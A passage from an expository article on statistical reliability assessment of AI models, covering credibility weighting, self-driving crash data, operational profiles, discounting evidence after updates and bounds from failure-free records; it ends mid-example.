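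All these remedies depend on assigning each task to the right context. Herd and colleagues deliberately mislabelled some clear-day detections as fog at dawn and found that even a small share visibly raised the estimate for fog. With their counts, relabelling 1% of the clear-day pedestrians would raise that estimate from 0.25 to about 0.51. A few chats mislabelled as coding tasks could make coding look safer in the same way. When the context is uncertain, Herd and colleagues divide each observation between the possible contexts, so a failure with an 80% chance of belonging to one context counts as 0.8 of a failure there. The evaluator would have to divide successful tasks the same way.

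### A trial with self-driving cars

*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) applies a hierarchical model to crashes involving Waymo's driverless cars. An insurer may have to price coverage in a new city using records from a few others with different roads, weather and pedestrians. An AI evaluator has much the same problem when people use a model in a new context.

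In Jang's model, the number of crashes follows a Poisson distribution whose mean is the crash rate times the miles driven. The logarithm of the rate is a sum of several parts:

- a baseline, plus the effects of six measured conditions, such as rain and the share of night driving
- an effect for each city and each software version
- an effect for each combination of city and version.

The effects for cities, versions and their combinations vary around zero, by amounts the model estimates from the data. In a simplified model with only city effects, the weight on a city's own record is approximately *Nτ*²/(*Nτ*² + 1), where *N* is the number of crashes observed and *τ* is the standard deviation of the city effects. Unlike Bühlmann's weight, this weight rises with the number of crashes observed, which is useful when a small context has an alarming record. If *τ* is 1, a record with four crashes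 gets a weight of 0.8 on the logarithmic scale.

This version treats all cities as equally relevant to each other. Jang also tried a learned measure of similarity, which used seven cities divided into 5,239 hexagons about 460 metres across. Public data on roads, population, land use and past crashes described each hexagon. A small neural network learned to place hexagons near each other if human drivers crashed at similar rates in them. A city's position is the average of its hexagons' positions, and the model assumes that cities with nearby positions have similar effects. On a scale where 1 means identical, Austin and Phoenix scored 0.91.

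The data were 648 crashes that Waymo reported to US regulators between June 2025 and April 2026, over an estimated 116 million miles. They include crashes that were not Waymo's fault, and the crash rate is more than ten times the rate of liability claims found in earlier research, so the results are not insurance prices. As a first step Jang calculated ordinary Bühlmann–Straub weights:

| City | Miles (millions) | Crashes | Crashes per million miles | *Z* | Revised rate |
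|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 36.4 | 254 | 7.0 | 0.39 | 6.1 |
| Phoenix | 46.6 | 134 | 2.9 | 0.46 | 4.4 |
| Los Angeles | 25.7 | 186 | 7.2 | 0.32 | 6.1 |
| Austin | 7.3 | 74 | 10.2 | 0.12 | 6.1 |

Austin has the fewest miles and the highest crash rate, yet its revised rate is the same as San Francisco's and Los Angeles's. At that rate, Austin should have had about 45 crashes instead of 74. Austin's own crash rate gets little weight because Jang used a *k* of about 56 million miles, based on how much crash rates varied between software versions and quarters within each city. If crashes were independent and each city's rate constant, the textbook formulas would give a *k* of about 0.7 million miles. Austin's weight would then be 0.91 and its revised rate 9.7. The estimate for Austin, the hard case, therefore depends almost entirely on how the evaluator measures variation within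 a city.

Austin's crash rate is uncertain too. Jang divided the miles between cities according to their shares of all Waymo's driving up to December 2025. Waymo opened its Austin service to the public only in March 2025, so Austin probably had a larger share of recent miles, and a lower crash rate, than Jang estimated.

To compare the models, Jang left out one city at a time, fitted each model to the other three, and calculated the log-likelihood of the missing city's crashes. Scores closer to zero are better:

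| Model | Total score over four cities |
|---|---|
| One crash rate for every city | −133.2 |
| Independent city effects | −28.2 |
| Similarity in human drivers' crash rates | −29.6 |
| Learned similarity | −30.2 |
| Similarity in measured conditions | −30.2 |

Jang describes this as a decisive win for partial pooling over no pooling, but the losing model pools the cities completely. The independent-effects model has no record from the missing city, and it does better largely because it allows for a city that differs from the average and so makes a less confident prediction. This result is a good reason to stop using one rate for every context, but it doesn't show that anyone can predict which contexts will be worse.

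The learned similarity did worse than independent effects, mostly because of Austin, whose closest match, Phoenix, had the lowest crash rate of the four cities. Streets that are similar for human drivers may not be similar for Waymo's software, though Jang found that the ranking of the partial-pooling models changed between runs. In simulations where the learned similarity was correct by design, it took about twelve cities to have an 80% chance of detecting its advantage over similarity in measured conditions. Four cities are therefore too few to show whether the learned similarity is better, and three or four broad contexts would be too few for an AI developer.

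Jang also predicted crash rates for three new cities, with medians of 0.68 per million miles in Miami, 0.98 in Denver and 1.18 in Boston. All are far below 2.9, the lowest rate in the four existing cities, probably because the published formula for a new city leaves out the effect of the software version. Including that effect for the version involved in about 99% of the crashes would multiply the rates by about six, putting the medians between roughly 4 and 7. The 95% interval for Miami, from 0.05 to 11.3, better shows how little the model could predict.

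### Weighting a model by how people use it

Once an evaluator has a failure rate for each context, the overall rate is the average of those rates, weighted by each context's share of use. Software engineers call the set of shares an operational profile. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) makes this profile an explicit part of its method, HIP-LLM.

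HIP-LLM defines reliability as the probability that a model completes a given number of future tasks without failing. At the failure rates in the opening table, a model's chance of completing 1,000 tasks without failing is about 90% in chat and 14% in autonomous coding.

HIP-LLM groups tasks into subdomains, such as basic Python programming, and subdomains into domains, such as coding. Subdomains in the same domain share a prior, so the estimate for a subdomain with little data draws on evidence from the others. Different domains do not share evidence. The evaluator then combines the success rates using the operational profile. Because experts can rarely justify one exact prior, HIP-LLM accepts a range of priors and returns a range of results.

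Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues tested four language models on two coding benchmarks and two reading benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 90.9% of questions correctly on one reading benchmark and 55.2% on the other, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 90.0% and 84.0%. They then varied the harder benchmark's share of reading tasks from 10% to 90%. When the scores are weighted by these shares, GPT-4o's success rate falls from 87% to 59%, while Sonnet's falls only from 89% to 85%. A change in use can therefore more than triple one model's failure rate while raising another's much less.

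The evidence for the rest of the method is weaker. One simulation had a known success rate of 58.6% and 100 to 1,000 tasks per subdomain. Separate estimates for each subdomain missed the true rate by 0.8 percentage points when given the correct profile. HIP-LLM's range of priors gave errors of 0.4 to 1.2 points, so sharing evidence brought no clear gain. Using benchmark sizes as the profile raised the error of the separate estimates to 1.3 points. With larger samples, two of HIP-LLM's three reported ranges of medians lie outside its 90% intervals, which suggests a mistake in the calculations. The overall ranking also places GPT-4o second, although it should be last based on its benchmark scores and the stated weights.

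HIP-LLM also assumes that tasks are independent and that the model's memory is cleared after each one, so it does not cover agents that carry information between tasks. Its experiments based their profiles on benchmark sizes, which have no particular connection with what people ask. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026), a later article by one of HIP-LLM's developers, proposes estimating profiles from records of use and collecting extra data on rare uses with serious consequences. For the model in the opening table, reviewers could check every coding task but only a small sample of chats, then weight the results by each context's true share of use.

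Zhao also discusses how finely to divide use into contexts. The accuracy of one older model, LLaMA-2-13B, differed by up to 76 percentage points between prompt formats with the same meaning, so even a narrow context can contain very different risks. But dividing contexts further leaves less evidence in each. Zhao recommends making distinctions that matter to the claim and that the available data can support.

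A change in the mix of uses can reveal an error that didn't show in the earlier total. The revised rates of 10.4, 17.8 and 24.6 reproduced March's 113 failures exactly, because coding was too rare for its underestimated rate to affect the total. The same rates predict 124 failures for April's tasks, but 212 occurred. Replacing the coding rate of 24.6 with 176, the estimate that used coding's own test, raises the prediction to 203.

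An evaluator who doesn't know next month's mix of tasks can calculate the overall rate for several plausible mixes, as Zhao suggests. If document work makes up 10% of tasks and coding between 1% and 10%, the overall rate will be between about 13 and 30 per 100,000, even if the model does not change.

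## How updates and changing use age the evidence

The calculations for different mixes of tasks apply only to a model that stays the same. But developers replace the model, rewrite its instructions, add tools and adjust filters, sometimes within weeks. Each change makes the field record a less reliable guide to future failures, so the evaluator has to decide how much of it to keep.

Some engineering standards accept past use as evidence only for an identical system in identical conditions. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, note this rule in IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, and find it too strict. A small change can sharply reduce reliability, but it rarely does, so the old record is still relevant. It should count for less after a change, but it is hard to work out how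 much less.

### What survives each kind of change

The overall failure rate is again an average over types of use. Salako and colleagues write it as Σ *tq*, where *t* is the share of demands of one type and *q* is the failure rate on that type. Different changes affect different terms, which helps to show which evidence still applies.

New users mainly change each task type's share of use. If their tasks resemble the old ones within each type, the old failure rates still apply and the evaluator only has to reweight them. But it can be wrong to assume that new uses resemble old ones. Engineers reused a guidance unit from the Ariane 4 rocket in Ariane 5 because they mistakenly believed the new rocket would place no greater demands on it.

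Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, estimate how much an old safety record still counts when only the conditions change. In their invented example, a self-driving car has completed a winter without a dangerous failure and now faces summer, when adverse scenarios make up 9% of driving, down from 14%. The assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter, and wants to show that the car fails in fewer than one in 1,000 scenarios. A thousand failure-free winter scenarios then replace only about 120 failure-free summer ones. A longer winter record adds little, because it can't show whether summer is more dangerous. An AI developer whose users move from chat to autonomous coding couldn't start from the belief that the new use is no more dangerous.

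A new tool adds types of demand that the old record doesn't cover. For example, no amount of use without a browser could have revealed calculator hacking. The record still applies to turns where the model doesn't have the tool, and probably to many where it has the tool but doesn't need it.

Changing a safeguard doesn't change how often the model itself fails, but it does change the share of failures that reach users. Suppose a model produces 50 harmful drafts per 100,000 turns and a filter stops 80% of them, so users see ten. If the developer logged the drafts, the rate of 50 still applies when the filter is replaced, and only the new filter needs testing. If the developer logged only the ten that users saw, the evaluator also needs to know what share the old filter stopped in order to estimate the draft rate.

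Editing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, can change every *q* at once, even though the model itself stays the same. Evidence about what the model can do mostly still applies after an edit, but evidence about what it tends to do may not. The developer can rerun a sample of past conversations with the old and new prompts to see how much the failure rate changes.

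A new model version puts every *q* in doubt. The shares of use carry over, at least at first, as do the usual reporting delays. The old failure rates are still a fair forecast for the new model, as Williams and colleagues found for GPT-5.4, but the evaluator should not treat them as observations of it.

### Letting old evidence fade

Some changes have no date. Users slowly find new things to do with a model, and Williams and colleagues saw failure rates move from week to week within one deployment. An evaluator can allow for this by letting evidence fade. Each week, all the failures and tasks already in the record keep a fraction *d* of their weight. If people complete *w* tasks a week, the effective exposure is

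*w* + *wd* + *wd*² + … , which never exceeds *w*/(1 − *d*).

The credibility weight therefore has a ceiling below 1:

*Z* < *w*/[*w* + *k*(1 − *d*)].

With 100,000 tasks a week and a *d* of 0.9, the effective exposure approaches one million tasks. If *k* is 500,000, *Z* can't pass two thirds. It reaches 0.57 after ten weeks and 0.65 after six months, whereas without fading it would be 0.84 by then and still rising. The ceiling depends heavily on *d*:

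| Fraction kept each week (*d*) | Weeks until evidence loses half its weight | Largest effective exposure, in tasks | Ceiling on *Z* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 69 | 10 million | 0.95 |
| 0.95 | 14 | 2 million | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 1 million | 0.67 |
| 0.75 | 2.4 | 400,000 | 0.44 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 200,000 | 0.29 |

The ceiling matters most for rare failures. If the tests predict a failure once in 500,000 tasks, with a CV of 1, a *k* of 500,000 is appropriate. In the opening case, where *k* is 5,000, the ceiling is 0.995 even when *d* is 0.9.

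This formula also keeps the tests at full weight as they age, which is reasonable only if the developer repeats them as the product changes. Otherwise, their weight should shrink too. After a year at a *d* of 0.9, test evidence worth 500,000 tasks would be worth about 2,100, and *Z* would be 0.998. The field record would then get nearly all the weight because the tests were even more out of date than it was, and the estimate would still rest on only about a million tasks' worth of evidence.

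Steady fading adjusts too slowly to sudden changes. Suppose an update raises a failure rate from 20 to 60 per 100,000 tasks. With a *d* of 0.9, the faded record gives a rate of 24 after one week and 34 after four, and takes 20 weeks to pass 55. But the first week would contain about 60 failures, where the old rate implied 20. When the evaluator knows the date of a change, it is better to cut the old record's weight once, on that date, and start a separate record.

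*d* is hard to choose by judgement, but an evaluator can estimate it from how well old results predict later ones. *Logistic Credibility with Temporal Decay* (Morris, 2026) does this for insurance by extending the Bühlmann–Straub formula. A single statistical fit estimates the credibility weight, the speed at which old years lose influence, and the benchmark that receives the remaining weight. The credibility weight depends on exposure before any fading is applied, so the ceiling described above doesn't limit it.

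Morris used ten years of results from 96 American insurers of commercial vehicles, treating each insurer as one customer. He trained the model on 2001 to 2005, with earlier years as history, then used it to predict 2006 and 2007. Its premium-weighted squared error was 25% lower than that of standard Bühlmann–Straub, with a 90% interval for the reduction of 7% to 42%.

Most of that gain doesn't need the joint fit. Morris patched Bühlmann–Straub in three steps, using a separate *k* for each size of company, a better benchmark and fading. The patched version came within 2.5% of the new model and beat it in one of the two test years. It did worse for small companies, whose error rose by 34% when fading was added. An evaluator with a working formula can therefore get most of the benefit by adding a discount, but should check that the estimates for small contexts haven't become worse.

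The best rate for fading out old results also varied with the insurer's size. The best weight for results from two years back was only 13% of last year's for large insurers, compared with 84% for medium ones and 60% for small ones. A large insurer's latest year contains enough claims to be informative by itself, while a small insurer has to average several years to reduce the effect of chance. The same reasoning suggests a low *d* for consumer chat, where evidence is plentiful, and a higher one for a context with a few thousand tasks a month. The percentages describe yearly insurance losses, so they shouldn't be reused for AI models.

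### A replacement thought to be better

Developers usually release an update because they think it is an improvement, but a good record for the old version may not support the new one as strongly. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, examine this inference from old version to new for software such as a nuclear reactor's shutdown system, where the replacement faces the same demands as the original. They use conservative Bayesian inference, which finds the worst answer consistent with the beliefs an assessor can justify.

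Suppose the old system fails once in 1,000 demands, and the assessor is 90% confident that the new one is no worse. In the worst case, the new system also fails once in 1,000 demands if that belief is right and every time if it is wrong. The expected failure rate is then 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 1, or about 10%. Complete certainty would lower it only to one in 1,000, because "no worse" doesn't imply any improvement.

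A little clean use of the new system rules out the most extreme failure rates. If the assessor is 99% sure that the old system fails at most once in 1,000 demands, and 90% sure that the new one is no worse, the worst-case rate starts at 11%. It falls to 0.5% after ten clean runs and to 0.104% after 1,000, but no number of clean runs takes it below 0.1%. To get lower, the assessor needs evidence that the old system may have failed much less often than once in 1,000 demands. Besides a good record for the old system, then, the assessor needs some clean use of the new one and strong grounds for thinking that the change did no harm.

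Some changes give better grounds than others for believing that the new version is at least as safe as the old one. If a developer adds a monitor that can only block actions, the new system should fail only where the old one would have, unless the monitor introduces a fault. Bug fixes usually help, and the record of similar fixes shows how often they made things worse. A better development process is weaker evidence because, as Salako and colleagues point out, it concerns systems in general, and the system in question may be an unlucky exception. A run of successful updates also doesn't show that the latest one is safe. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) warns that a forecast based on the trend won't reflect a harmful update until the next failure.

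These arguments are harder to make for a language model. Retraining it to stop one kind of failure changes the same weights that produce the rest of its behaviour, so a developer can't assume everything else stayed the same. A statistical check on each update could help. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) describes one for AI systems that improve themselves. The check limits the expected share of unacceptable updates among those it accepts. A limit of 5% would give some basis for confidence in a typical accepted update, although the check can only reject updates for problems its tests measure.

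Even a small chance that the new version is worse can be expensive. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* works through the case of a self-driving car whose maker wants to show, with 95% confidence, that it causes no more deaths per mile than human drivers. The assessor begins 90% confident that the old version is 100 times safer than that. The old version then drives 69 million miles without a death, which is enough to establish the claim for that version. The new version's requirement depends on how sure the assessor is that it is no worse:

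| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further death-free miles it needs |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

The last figure is more than twice what the old version needed. The main source of doubt is the 20% chance that the new version is worse, and only miles driven by the new version can reduce it. An assessor who ignored the old version and started again would have to justify a strong initial belief in the new version's safety. The old version needed only 69 million miles because of such a belief, and the calculation here doesn't give the new version a separate one.

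Even when a new system is certain to be no worse than the old one, assessors can be too optimistic about it. Littlewood and colleagues show that this happens when assessors take the probability distribution for the old system's failure rate, apply it to the new system, and update it on the new system's clean runs. In one of their examples, the old system's average failure rate is about one in 1,000. After 100,000 clean runs of the new system, this ordinary updating gives about 9 failures per million demands, but the worst case consistent with the new system being no worse is 26 per million. The clean runs rule out high failure rates, but if the old system was bad, the new one could be no worse and still be mediocre, failing just rarely enough to get through the tests. Pooling the two versions' records in the credibility formula relies on the same updating, so it can also be too optimistic.

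### Expiry dates and declared dependencies

An evaluator can't discount a record sensibly without knowing which system produced it. Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, proposes a register in which each piece of evidence carries a "configuration pin", a note of the exact model, prompts, tools, permissions, data sources, memory and safeguards in place at the time. Each entry also has an owner, a date for review and, if needed, a hard expiry date. The people who keep the register declare which components the evidence depends on, and how strongly. When something changes, the size of the change and the strength of the dependency together determine what happens:

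| How strongly the evidence depends on the component | Patch | Minor change | Major change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Review | Retest | Invalid |
| Relevant | No effect | Review | Retest |
| Peripheral | No effect | No effect | Review |

"Review" means a person confirms that the evidence still holds. Evidence marked "retest" can support an existing authorisation until a stated deadline, but can't justify giving the system more authority. "Invalid" evidence supports nothing, and any claim that relied on it becomes unresolved. In Srivastava's invented example, an agent that handles refunds receives a major model update. The update invalidates only the evidence that depends critically on the model, and evidence that doesn't depend on it still stands.

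Two of the rules close loopholes. Evidence with no declared dependencies needs retesting after any update larger than a patch, so leaving dependencies undeclared doesn't avoid retesting. Permission to operate the system can't outlast the hard expiry date of any evidence that supports it.

Srivastava states that none of this has been empirically validated, and the table's entries are illustrative defaults. The table's weakest point is probably its reliance on how a change is labelled. A developer may call a one-line edit to a system prompt a patch, although it could alter the model's behaviour in every conversation. Classifying a change by how much it affects the results of a short standard test would be safer than classifying it by how much text or code it touches.

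The framework also doesn't cover how many small changes add up, and tells organisations to set their own limit. This is a serious gap for a product that changes every week. If each update has a 1% chance of making the model worse, there is an 18% chance that at least one of 20 updates did, which is close to the doubt that led to the 170 million miles. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026), a study of AI agents that modify themselves, suggests a remedy. Comparing the current system directly with the starting one has a single margin of error, while adding up the measured effects of every update has one for each update. A developer could run the current model and the last fully tested one on the same tasks every few months. Some of those tasks should be new, because *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) warns that developers who keep reusing the same test feedback need either fresh evidence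 or a statistical correction.

### Discarding too much or keeping too much

The credibility formula can put a price on both mistakes. Suppose the old record contains *m* expected failures, and an update typically changes the failure rate by a fraction *u* of its value. By the same reasoning that limited the value of a larger test, the old record is then worth

*m*/(1 + *mu*²)

expected failures as evidence about the new version. This never exceeds 1/*u*². If updates typically move the rate by 10%, a long record can be worth up to 100 expected failures. If they move it by 50%, it is worth at most four. For the change of model from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, the errors measured earlier imply a limit of about 1.3.

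Take a failure that the tests predict 20 times per 100,000 tasks, with a CV of 1. The old version completed a million tasks, the new one has completed 10,000, and the developer has repeated the tests. The typical error of the revised rate, as a percentage of the predicted one, is then:

| Typical change at an update | Old record discarded | Old record kept in full | Old record given its proper weight |
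|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 58% | 12% | 12% |
| 50% | 58% | 50% | 38% |
| 100% | 58% | 99% | 50% |
| 200% | 58% | 197% | 55% |

When updates are large, discarding the record is safer than keeping all of it, because discarding it can add only a limited amount of error, while the error from keeping it has no limit. When updates are small, discarding the record wastes most of what the developer knows. Giving the record partial weight works at least as well as either extreme if the evaluator has a reasonable value for *u*, which they can estimate from the rates before and after earlier updates.

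Frequent resets also keep a field record from gaining much weight. In the earlier example, a developer who updates weekly and restarts the record each time never has more than 100,000 tasks, so *Z* can't exceed one sixth. The tests would keep most of the weight for as long as the product existed, even if each week's record contradicted them.

A developer might like that result, since a minor update would let it discard an embarrassing record. The fraction of the evidence that each kind of update preserves should therefore be fixed in advance, as *Z* should. If a developer wants to drop old failures sooner because an update fixed them, it should provide separate evidence that the fix worked, starting with a rerun of the cases that failed.

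## What a record without failures proves

The field record usually contains no examples of the failures that developers most want to rule out. A clean record is evidence that a failure is rare, but no amount of use can show that its rate is zero. A record that covers more use can support a lower estimate of the rate, but the estimate also depends on assumptions that can't be checked from the record.

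### The rule of three

If each use fails independently with probability *p*, the chance of *n* uses without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*, or roughly *e*^(−*np*). This chance drops to about 5% when *np* reaches 3, so after *n* uses without a failure, statisticians take 3/*n* as a 95% upper bound on the failure rate. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) credits the general form of this bound to Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983). It calculates from the exact formula that ruling out a 1% failure rate at 95% confidence takes 299 prompts without a failure.

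Suppose the 10,000 turns in the opening case had contained no false reports instead of five. The upper bound on the rate would be 30 per 100,000, which is still above the 20 predicted from the tests. At the predicted rate, 10,000 turns would contain two false reports on average, and none about 14% of the time. The evaluator would therefore have no good reason to reject the prediction.

The "95%" describes the method. A model with a failure rate above the bound would produce such a clean record less than 5% of the time. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) contrasts this with the Bayesian meaning of confidence, the probability that this particular system's rate is below the bound. That probability depends on what the assessor believed beforehand.

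The rule assumes that uses are independent, that conditions stay the same and that reviewers catch every failure. If the 10,000 turns came from 500 automated jobs that each repeated one task, the record may contain little more than 500 independent uses, which would raise the bound from 30 to about 600 per 100,000. If the model was updated halfway through, only the last 5,000 turns are direct evidence about the current version, so the bound doubles to 60. If reviewers catch only 40% of failures, *n* falls to 4,000 and the bound rises to 75. If nobody knows what share of failures people report, a record without failures gives no firm bound.

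The rule also requires a count. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that a reported 0%, without a denominator or a rounding rule, doesn't establish that nobody saw a failure. A published "0.0%" could mean no failures in 50 attempts, which gives an upper bound of about 6% on the failure rate, or four in 10,000, which gives a bound of about 0.1%.

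An evaluator who tracks 20 kinds of failure and sees none of them can apply the bound to all 20 together, because their combined count is also zero. More often, some kinds have appeared and the evaluator is worried about kinds that nobody has seen. The Good–Turing method estimates the chance that the next use will reveal a new kind by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of uses. If four kinds of failure have each appeared once in 10,000 uses, the chance is about 4 in 10,000.

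Developers tend to check such an estimate repeatedly and stop testing when it looks good, which makes an ordinary confidence bound too optimistic. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) derive an upper bound that stays valid whenever the developer stops. On records of real coding sessions, it was also tighter than a Good–Turing bound that made no allowance for repeated checks. The basic method assumes that test tasks are drawn independently from the tasks people will bring after release, but they extend it to cases where the two differ in known ways.

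### How low a rate can use establish?

Showing that a failure happens less than once in a million uses takes three million uses without a failure, and showing that it happens less than once in a billion takes three billion. A deployment that handles 100,000 tasks a week would need seven months for the first and almost 600 years for the second, and the model couldn't be updated during that time. A popular chat product would reach three billion turns much sooner, but someone would have to check them all for failures.

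Butler and Finelli argued in 1993 that measuring extremely low failure rates in life-critical software was infeasible. In the same year, Littlewood and Strigini argued that testing alone could not establish such rates, so claims about them had to rest partly on other evidence. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) adds that Bayesian methods can ease the problem, but that cautious versions need prior beliefs strong enough to heavily influence the answer.

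Testing achieves little without such beliefs. If an assessor starts by treating every failure rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then after *n* clean uses the probability that the next *n* will also be clean is (*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 1). This is close to one half when *n* is large, so even a million clean uses give only about a 50% chance that the next million will be clean.

A small clean test is also poor evidence for choosing between two low rates. Kaur considers a test of 520 prompts and asks how far the result should shift the odds between a suspected failure rate and one half as high:

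| Suspected rate | No failures multiply the odds of the higher rate by | One failure multiplies them by |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.77 | 1.54 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.97 | 1.95 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.997 | 1.99 |

If the suspected rate is 1 in 100, the test should produce about five failures, so a single failure favours the lower rate. At 1 in 100,000, a clean test changes almost nothing, while one failure nearly doubles the odds of the higher rate. A clean record and a single failure are equally strong evidence when the suspected rate is about 0.69/*n*, where *n* is the number of turns. For a field record of 10,000 turns, that is about 7 per 100,000. Below that rate, a single failure is the stronger evidence.

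Kaur concludes that, for the rarest harms, developers should look for tests that better distinguish safe models from unsafe ones instead of asking for larger benchmarks. Suppose a skilled attack succeeds 90% of the time against an unsafe model and 10% of the time against a safe one. One failed attack then cuts the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine. Getting the same reduction from ordinary prompts would take about 4,400 without a failure, at a suspected failure rate of 1 in 1,000. These figures are invented, and the two attack success rates are hard to measure. If the attack succeeds 90% of the time against both kinds of model, a failed attempt provides no evidence about which kind is being tested.

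### What the credibility formula assumes

When no failures have been observed, Bühlmann's weighted average reduces to (1 − *Z*)*μ*, where *μ* is the failure rate predicted by the tests and 1 − *Z* is the weight given to that prediction. Suppose the tests predict one failure per million turns, with a coefficient of variation of 1. After a million turns without a failure, *Z* is one half and the revised rate is 0.5 per million. After ten million, the revised rate is 0.09 per million.

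These figures are exact only for a gamma prior. Others with the same mean and CV, and so the same *Z*, can give very different answers. The table compares the gamma prior with a lognormal one, and with a prior that gives even chances to a rate of zero and a rate of two per million. The revised rates are per million turns:

| Clean turns | *Z* | Gamma prior | Lognormal prior | Even chances of 0 and 2 |
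|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.24 |
| 10 million | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.20 | Almost 0 |
| 100 million | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.04 | Almost 0 |

As a clean record gets longer, the answer depends more on how much probability the prior put on very low failure rates. The gamma prior gives about a 10% chance that the true rate is below one in ten million, and the lognormal gives about 1%. There are no data to show which is closer to the truth. The failure rates that Williams and colleagues compared with forecasts for GPT-5.4 were all at least 20 per million.

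Raising the CV from 1 to 10 gives the field record more weight. If that record is clean, the revised rate falls, so a large CV isn't a cautious choice for an evaluator who distrusts the tests. After only 100,000 clean turns, the revised rate is 0.91 per million with a CV of 1 and 0.09 with a CV of 10. This happens because a gamma prior with a CV of 10 and a mean of one per million puts about 90% of its probability on rates below one per billion. An evaluator who chose that prior to express doubt about the tests has in effect assumed that the model is probably almost perfect.

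### The worst prior that fits the evidence

Conservative Bayesian inference, the worst-case method that Littlewood and colleagues used for replaced systems, doesn't require the assessor to choose a shape for the prior. The assessor might claim only 90% confidence that the failure rate is at most one in a million. The method then finds the prior that fits this claim and gives the worst result.

Salako and Muhammad solve this problem for the probability that a system will get through its next *m* uses without failing. Suppose the assessor holds the 90% belief above, the model has completed a million clean uses, and the question is whether it will complete another million. The calculation has four steps:

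1. Put the 90% at exactly one in a million, the highest rate that the belief allows. At that rate, a million uses are all clean with probability *e*^(−1), or 0.37.
2. Before any use, the worst place for the other 10% is a rate of 1, where every use fails. The chance of a clean million is then 0.9 × 0.37, or 0.33.
3. After a million clean uses, very high rates are no longer credible, so putting the 10% there would do little harm. Let *y* be its new position, in failures per million. The chance of a second clean million is (0.9*e*^(−2) + 0.1*e*^(−2*y*)) / (0.9*e*^(−1) + 0.1*e*^(−*y*)).
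4. Find the *y* that makes this as small as possible. When past and future use are equal, the minimum comes where the expression equals 2*e*^(−*y*). This gives a *y* of 1.72 and a probability of 0.358.

A million clean uses have therefore raised the worst-case probability that the next million will also be clean only from 0.33 to 0.36. The worst case places the doubtful 10% at a failure rate of 1.72 per million, which is high enough to put the next million uses at risk but low enough that the last million could plausibly have passed without a failure.

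For comparison, a gamma prior with a CV of 1 can express the same 90% belief if its mean is 0.43 per million:

| Clean uses so far | Chance of a clean next million, gamma prior | Same chance, worst prior |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.697 | 0.331 |
| 1 million | 0.768 | 0.358 |
| 10 million | 0.925 | 0.366 |
| No limit | 1 | 0.368 |

Both columns are consistent with everything the assessor claimed to know. After ten million uses without a failure, more than half of the confidence under the gamma prior comes from the prior's shape. The worst case cannot exceed 0.368 because the assessor never claimed that the failure rate was lower than one in a million, and at exactly that rate the probability of a million uses without a failure is 0.368.

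Only a stronger belief can raise this limit. If the assessor could justify 90% confidence that the system never fails in this way, a million uses without a failure would raise the worst case from 0.90 to 0.97, and further such uses would keep raising it towards 1. Engineers sometimes make such a claim for simple software.

In the worked example, a single failure reduces the worst-case probability to zero, however many successes the record contains. The worst prior now puts the 90% at a failure rate of exactly zero, which the failure rules out, and the other 10% close to a rate of 1. To the complaint that this is too cautious, Salako and Muhammad reply that the assessor offered no evidence against it. To get a useful answer after a failure, the assessor must divide the possible rates into at least three ranges and justify a probability for each.

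Salako and Muhammad also measured how much more testing a cautious assessor needs. An assessor who treats all failure rates as equally likely needs 4,602 clean uses to be 99% sure that the next 46 will be clean. Salako and Muhammad then divided the failure rates into three ranges and kept the total probability this assessor gives to each range, but allowed it to be spread in any way within the range. The requirement rose to between about 39,000 and 47,000 clean uses, depending on where they drew the boundaries.

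Their results also bear on the common practice of fixing a failure, discarding the record and starting a new count. A model that fails in 30 of every 100,000 turns has a 5% chance of completing 10,000 turns without a failure. If the fixes never work and the developer restarts up to nine times, the chance of at least one clean run rises to 40%. A more cautious method is to keep the failure and the successes before it in the record, and to assume that the fix changed nothing. With this method, the assessor who needed 4,602 clean uses would need a total of 9,229 after one failure.

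One objection to conservative inference is that nobody believes the worst prior, which puts all its probability on two exact rates. The worst prior can also change with the question, so the method is conservative only about the claim being assessed. The evaluator also needs a basis for the 90% figure. These are good reasons to use the worst case as a check on a best estimate rather than report it as one. The choice of prior hardly matters if the worst case and the ordinary estimate are close, but if they are as far apart as 0.37 and 0.93, an evaluator who quotes the higher figure should explain what else supports it, because the clean record alone is not enough.

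### When uses share a fate

All of these calculations treat the uses as independent. Salako and Zhao drop that assumption in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022). Their model uses the overall failure rate and the chance that a use fails if the previous one did. If that chance is 1, every use has the same outcome as the first, so a million uses without a failure provide no more evidence than one.

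In one of their examples, the assessor is 75% confident that the failure rate is at most 1 per 100,000, and wants to show that it is at most 10 per 100,000. Suppose the assessor also allows a 1% chance that the uses are positively correlated. The figures below work out the lowest confidence in the claim that these beliefs allow:

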